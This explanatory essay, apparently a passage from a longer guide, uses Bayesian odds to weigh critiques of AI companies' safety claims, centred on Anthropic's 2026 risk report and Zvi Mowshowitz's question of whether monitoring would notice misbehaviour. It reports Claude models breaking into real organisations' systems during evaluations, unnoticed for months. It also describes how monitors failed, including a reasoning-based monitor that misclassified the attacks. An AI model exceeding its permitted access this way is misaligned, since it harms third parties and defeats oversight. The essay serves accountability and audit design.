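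3. Look for earlier work on that exact point. A thick file on water quality doesn't help unless somebody sampled the pool on a busy afternoon.
4. Judge the reply. A manager who produces afternoon samples has answered the parent, but one who repeats that the pool meets every standard has not.
5. Change your estimate by an amount that fits the reply.

### How much a reply should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of that change. It is simplest in terms of odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false. A 30 per cent chance is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is

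odds after the reply = odds before the reply × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this reply if the objection is right, divided by the probability of getting it if the objection is wrong. Here, an objection is "right" if the flaw it describes exists and the company has neither fixed nor answered it.

Suppose critics raise 2,000 objections, and in 1,000 of them they have found an existing flaw. The numbers here are invented for illustration, since nobody has counted how companies respond.

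| Reply | Objections with a live flaw | Objections without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We considered this", without details | 350 | 280 | 1.25 |
| A dated result from a relevant test | 50 | 300 | 0.17 |
| A concession | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Silence | 400 | 418 | 0.96 |

A bare "we considered this" only slightly raises the odds that the critic is right. Companies say it both when they have a good answer they want to keep secret and when they have no answer, but the ratio is slightly above 1 because a company that had run a good test would often mention it. A test result is much stronger evidence, though tests sometimes miss real flaws. A concession is very strong evidence because companies rarely admit to faults they don't have. Silence means little because, in these numbers, companies ignore critics about equally often whether they are right or wrong.

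If a reader starts with a 30 per cent chance that the objection is right and the company produces a test result, the new odds are

0.43 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Here that gives 0.07 ÷ 1.07, or about 7 per cent. The same calculation for other replies and starting chances gives these results:

| Reply | Starting at 5% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
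|---|---|---|---|
| "We considered this" | 6% | 35% | 65% |
| Dated test result | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Concession | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| Silence | 5% | 29% | 59% |

A reader's initial estimate of the chance that a critique is right often matters more than the company's reply. After seeing a reassuring test result, someone who started at 60 per cent can still have more doubt about the safety claim than someone who started at 5 per cent had before seeing it. Two people can therefore read the same exchange, reason correctly and still disagree. A low initial estimate suits an anonymous complaint that took minutes to write, and a higher one suits a careful review by people who know the subject.

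A test that would have gone well whether or not the flaw existed, like OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering ChatGPT update, has a likelihood ratio near 1, no matter how early it was run. Five executives who repeat the same assurance count as one reply, because you can multiply ratios only when each reply adds new information. Silence would count for more if a regulator had asked the question and the company had a good reason to answer.

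The result is the chance of a flaw in the safety case, not the chance of a disaster. But if the safety case concerns a catastrophe, even a 7 per cent chance of a flaw may justify further checks.

### "So, are you sure you would notice?"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's August risk report is a good example to weigh. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as low, partly because it had seen no sign of severe misbehaviour and thought its monitoring would probably have revealed any. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz asked, "are you sure you would notice?" He cited tests in which Claude had unintended access to the internet and broke into real websites. Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

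His facts came from Anthropic, mainly from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left these open to the internet without either knowing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began checking its records two days later, and within another day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the access either.

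Mowshowitz wrongly wrote that the AI had open access to the internet 141,006 times. That was the number of test runs Anthropic reviewed because Claude *could* have obtained access, and the three incidents involved only six runs. The mistake makes the lapse sound much bigger, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because one serious incident that went unnoticed for months is enough to raise the question.

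#### What the objection attacks

The objection is to Anthropic's evidence. A smoke alarm that has never gone off is reassuring only if it works. Mowshowitz still thought catastrophic harm in the near term was "clearly still unlikely", and that Anthropic would probably know if a model misbehaved across a wide range of situations. He was inclined to call the overall risk medium instead of low, partly for other reasons. For example, he objected that Anthropic had listed eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and then argued that each was unlikely or under control, which is little evidence about dangers missing from the list.

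#### What Anthropic had already done

Before Mowshowitz wrote, Anthropic's monitoring work had focused mainly on its own staff's use of Claude. According to his summary of the risk report, automated monitors checked much of this use, sometimes only by sampling, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Anthropic had also tested the monitors and published some unflattering results. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. A METR employee who looked for ways around the monitors found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

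Anthropic had examined whether it would notice misbehaviour by models its staff were using, but had paid much less attention to tests run by its partners. It conceded this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

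This concession is also Anthropic's best defence, because missing something where it rarely looked is weaker evidence about how well it monitors the areas it watches closely. But Anthropic had not realised that the neglected area needed monitoring, and a model trying to avoid detection would have reason to act wherever monitoring was weakest.

#### The account of 9 September

Anthropic's fuller account on 9 September strengthened the objection. The first search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what Claude did in each run. Because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, it relied on AI agents to search them. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, which had gone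 unnoticed since January.

Anthropic, not METR, found the incident, but it might not have done so that month without preparing for an outside review. In 2025, METR's request for details had similarly led Anthropic to find a mistake in its account of how it had trained its models.

Anthropic then searched much more widely, through about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is real evidence that nothing worse had happened, because the search could have turned up something worse. Finding all four known incidents also says something about how good the search was. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident, it would have caught all four with probability

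0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

Even a search that misses one incident in five would catch all four test incidents 41 per cent of the time, so the result is quite compatible with that miss rate. The same partner built all the tests, so the four cases were alike, and a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would catch such incidents now. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught them reliably. But a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because it relied on the model's reasoning and wrongly classified the systems under attack as simulated. Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it concluded that the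 models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

#### What the critique established

The objection has two versions, and it helps to weigh them separately. One is that Anthropic's monitoring had a serious gap in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has conceded this, so readers can be nearly certain of it, whatever they believed beforehand.

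The second is that Anthropic would also miss a model that tried to sabotage its work inside the company. The incidents are much weaker evidence for this. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company with poor internal monitoring has a 60 per cent chance of such a lapse in a partner's tests, and that a company with good internal monitoring has a 30 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 2, and a reader who starts at 30 per cent moves to

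0.43 × 2 = 0.86, or about 46 per cent

That is a substantial change, but it leaves the question open.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Someone who doubts that Anthropic would notice its own mistakes can fairly cite this lapse, although what Anthropic failed to notice was a missing safeguard rather than a misbehaving model.

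In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more misbehaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and said they had minimal real-world impact. These cases show that the problem extended beyond one partner's tests, but they are poor evidence that monitoring was failing, because good monitoring is meant to find them.

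Mowshowitz noticed that one thing Anthropic had published undermined another, which an outsider can do without secret information. He did not discover any of these failures himself, and he was grateful for the report because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. A company that discloses more gives its critics more material, and readers who punish it for disclosing will encourage other companies to say less.

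### Why companies hold back

Some evidence would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic held back most of the transcripts in July to protect the organisations that Claude had broken into. In October it left out their names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A precise list of what Anthropic's monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them, possibly including a future model trained on the list. Critics face the same problem. Mowshowitz doubted Anthropic's argument that nobody was likely to build hidden flaws into a model on purpose, but did not want to explain some of his doubts in public.

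Disclosing other evidence would help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for most of its redactions in METR's November study. The public has less reason to accept this justification, because secrecy also protects the company's lead.

Companies can also fairly complain that critics misread them. Mowshowitz apologised in advance for any errors of interpretation, since the risk report was 186 pages long and hard to get through. A false number can spread faster than its correction, and a company that corrects every false number may look defensive.

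Answering every critic takes time. If a company received 1,000 specific objections a year and spent four hours on each, that would take 4,000 hours, or about two people working full time. A large AI company can afford that. The harder problem is that the people best able to answer are usually the ones running the tests and fixing the flaws. A company could reasonably group similar objections and answer the strongest version of each.

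### Why secrecy can't earn trust

Critics can accept all these reasons for secrecy and still refuse to take the company's word. A good reason to withhold evidence explains why outsiders haven't seen it, but doesn't show what it contains. Neither companies nor critics can expect people to trust them by default if they withhold their evidence. If neither side can show its evidence, readers should stay close to their original view.

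Partial disclosure creates a subtler problem, because a company can choose which results to release. Suppose that a safe model passes a test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 30 per cent of the time. A pass is then three times as likely if the model is safe. Now suppose that the company runs three independent tests of this kind and publishes only one that the model passed. The chance that it has a pass to publish is

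safe model: 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999
unsafe model: 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

so the published pass is only about 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe. Nothing in the published result is false, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance what it will publish. Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process for reporting on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. This will help most if the criteria are public and somebody outside the company can check that Anthropic follows them.

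Critics accused of misreading a company's documents can fairly reply that some misreadings are careless, but others happen because the company left out the detail that would have prevented them.

### Audits and what auditors would need to see

A company that can't show its evidence to everyone can show it to a reviewer the public has reason to trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to Mowshowitz, did not. Anthropic agreed instead to let METR investigate the four incidents. METR would have at least eight weeks and wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees would be free to share confidential information with it. These are good terms, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could offer worse ones next time.

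Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits. How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors can see, and Anthropic's incidents suggest several things they would need.

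Auditors would need a full list of the company's records, including those from tests run by partners, and the right to choose which ones to read. The fourth incident was in transcripts that Anthropic's search had missed, so auditors who read only what the company had selected in July would have missed it too.

They would also need to measure how often the monitors fail. They could plant examples of misbehaviour without telling the monitoring team, then count how many it finds. If the monitors miss one case in 20, they will catch 60 planted cases in a row only about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Catching all 60 would therefore be good evidence that they miss fewer than one in 20, at least among cases like the planted ones. This result would answer Mowshowitz's question much better than a description of the monitors, and the company could publish it without revealing how to evade them.

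Auditors should also review dismissed warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Auditors could check a sample of dismissed warnings to see how often this happens, but they would need enough technical skill to judge each case again.

Auditors need some protection from the companies they audit. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, or at least require the company to explain why it replaced one. Auditors should also be free to tell the public when a conclusion depends on something they can't reveal, as METR was in November.

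A yearly audit would still be slow. Mowshowitz complained that the August report, which covered the period up to 15 July, was a month out of date when it appeared. An auditor visiting in December 2025 would have been too early for all four incidents, and the next annual visit would have come months after Anthropic found them. A serious incident or a much more capable model should therefore prompt an extra review.

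Finally, the public needs to know what the auditors saw, which tests they ran and what they could not settle. Readers can then treat the audit much like a dated test result. If the auditors certify only that the company passed, their audit is closer to a company's statement that "we considered this", although auditors have less reason than the company to offer reassurance.
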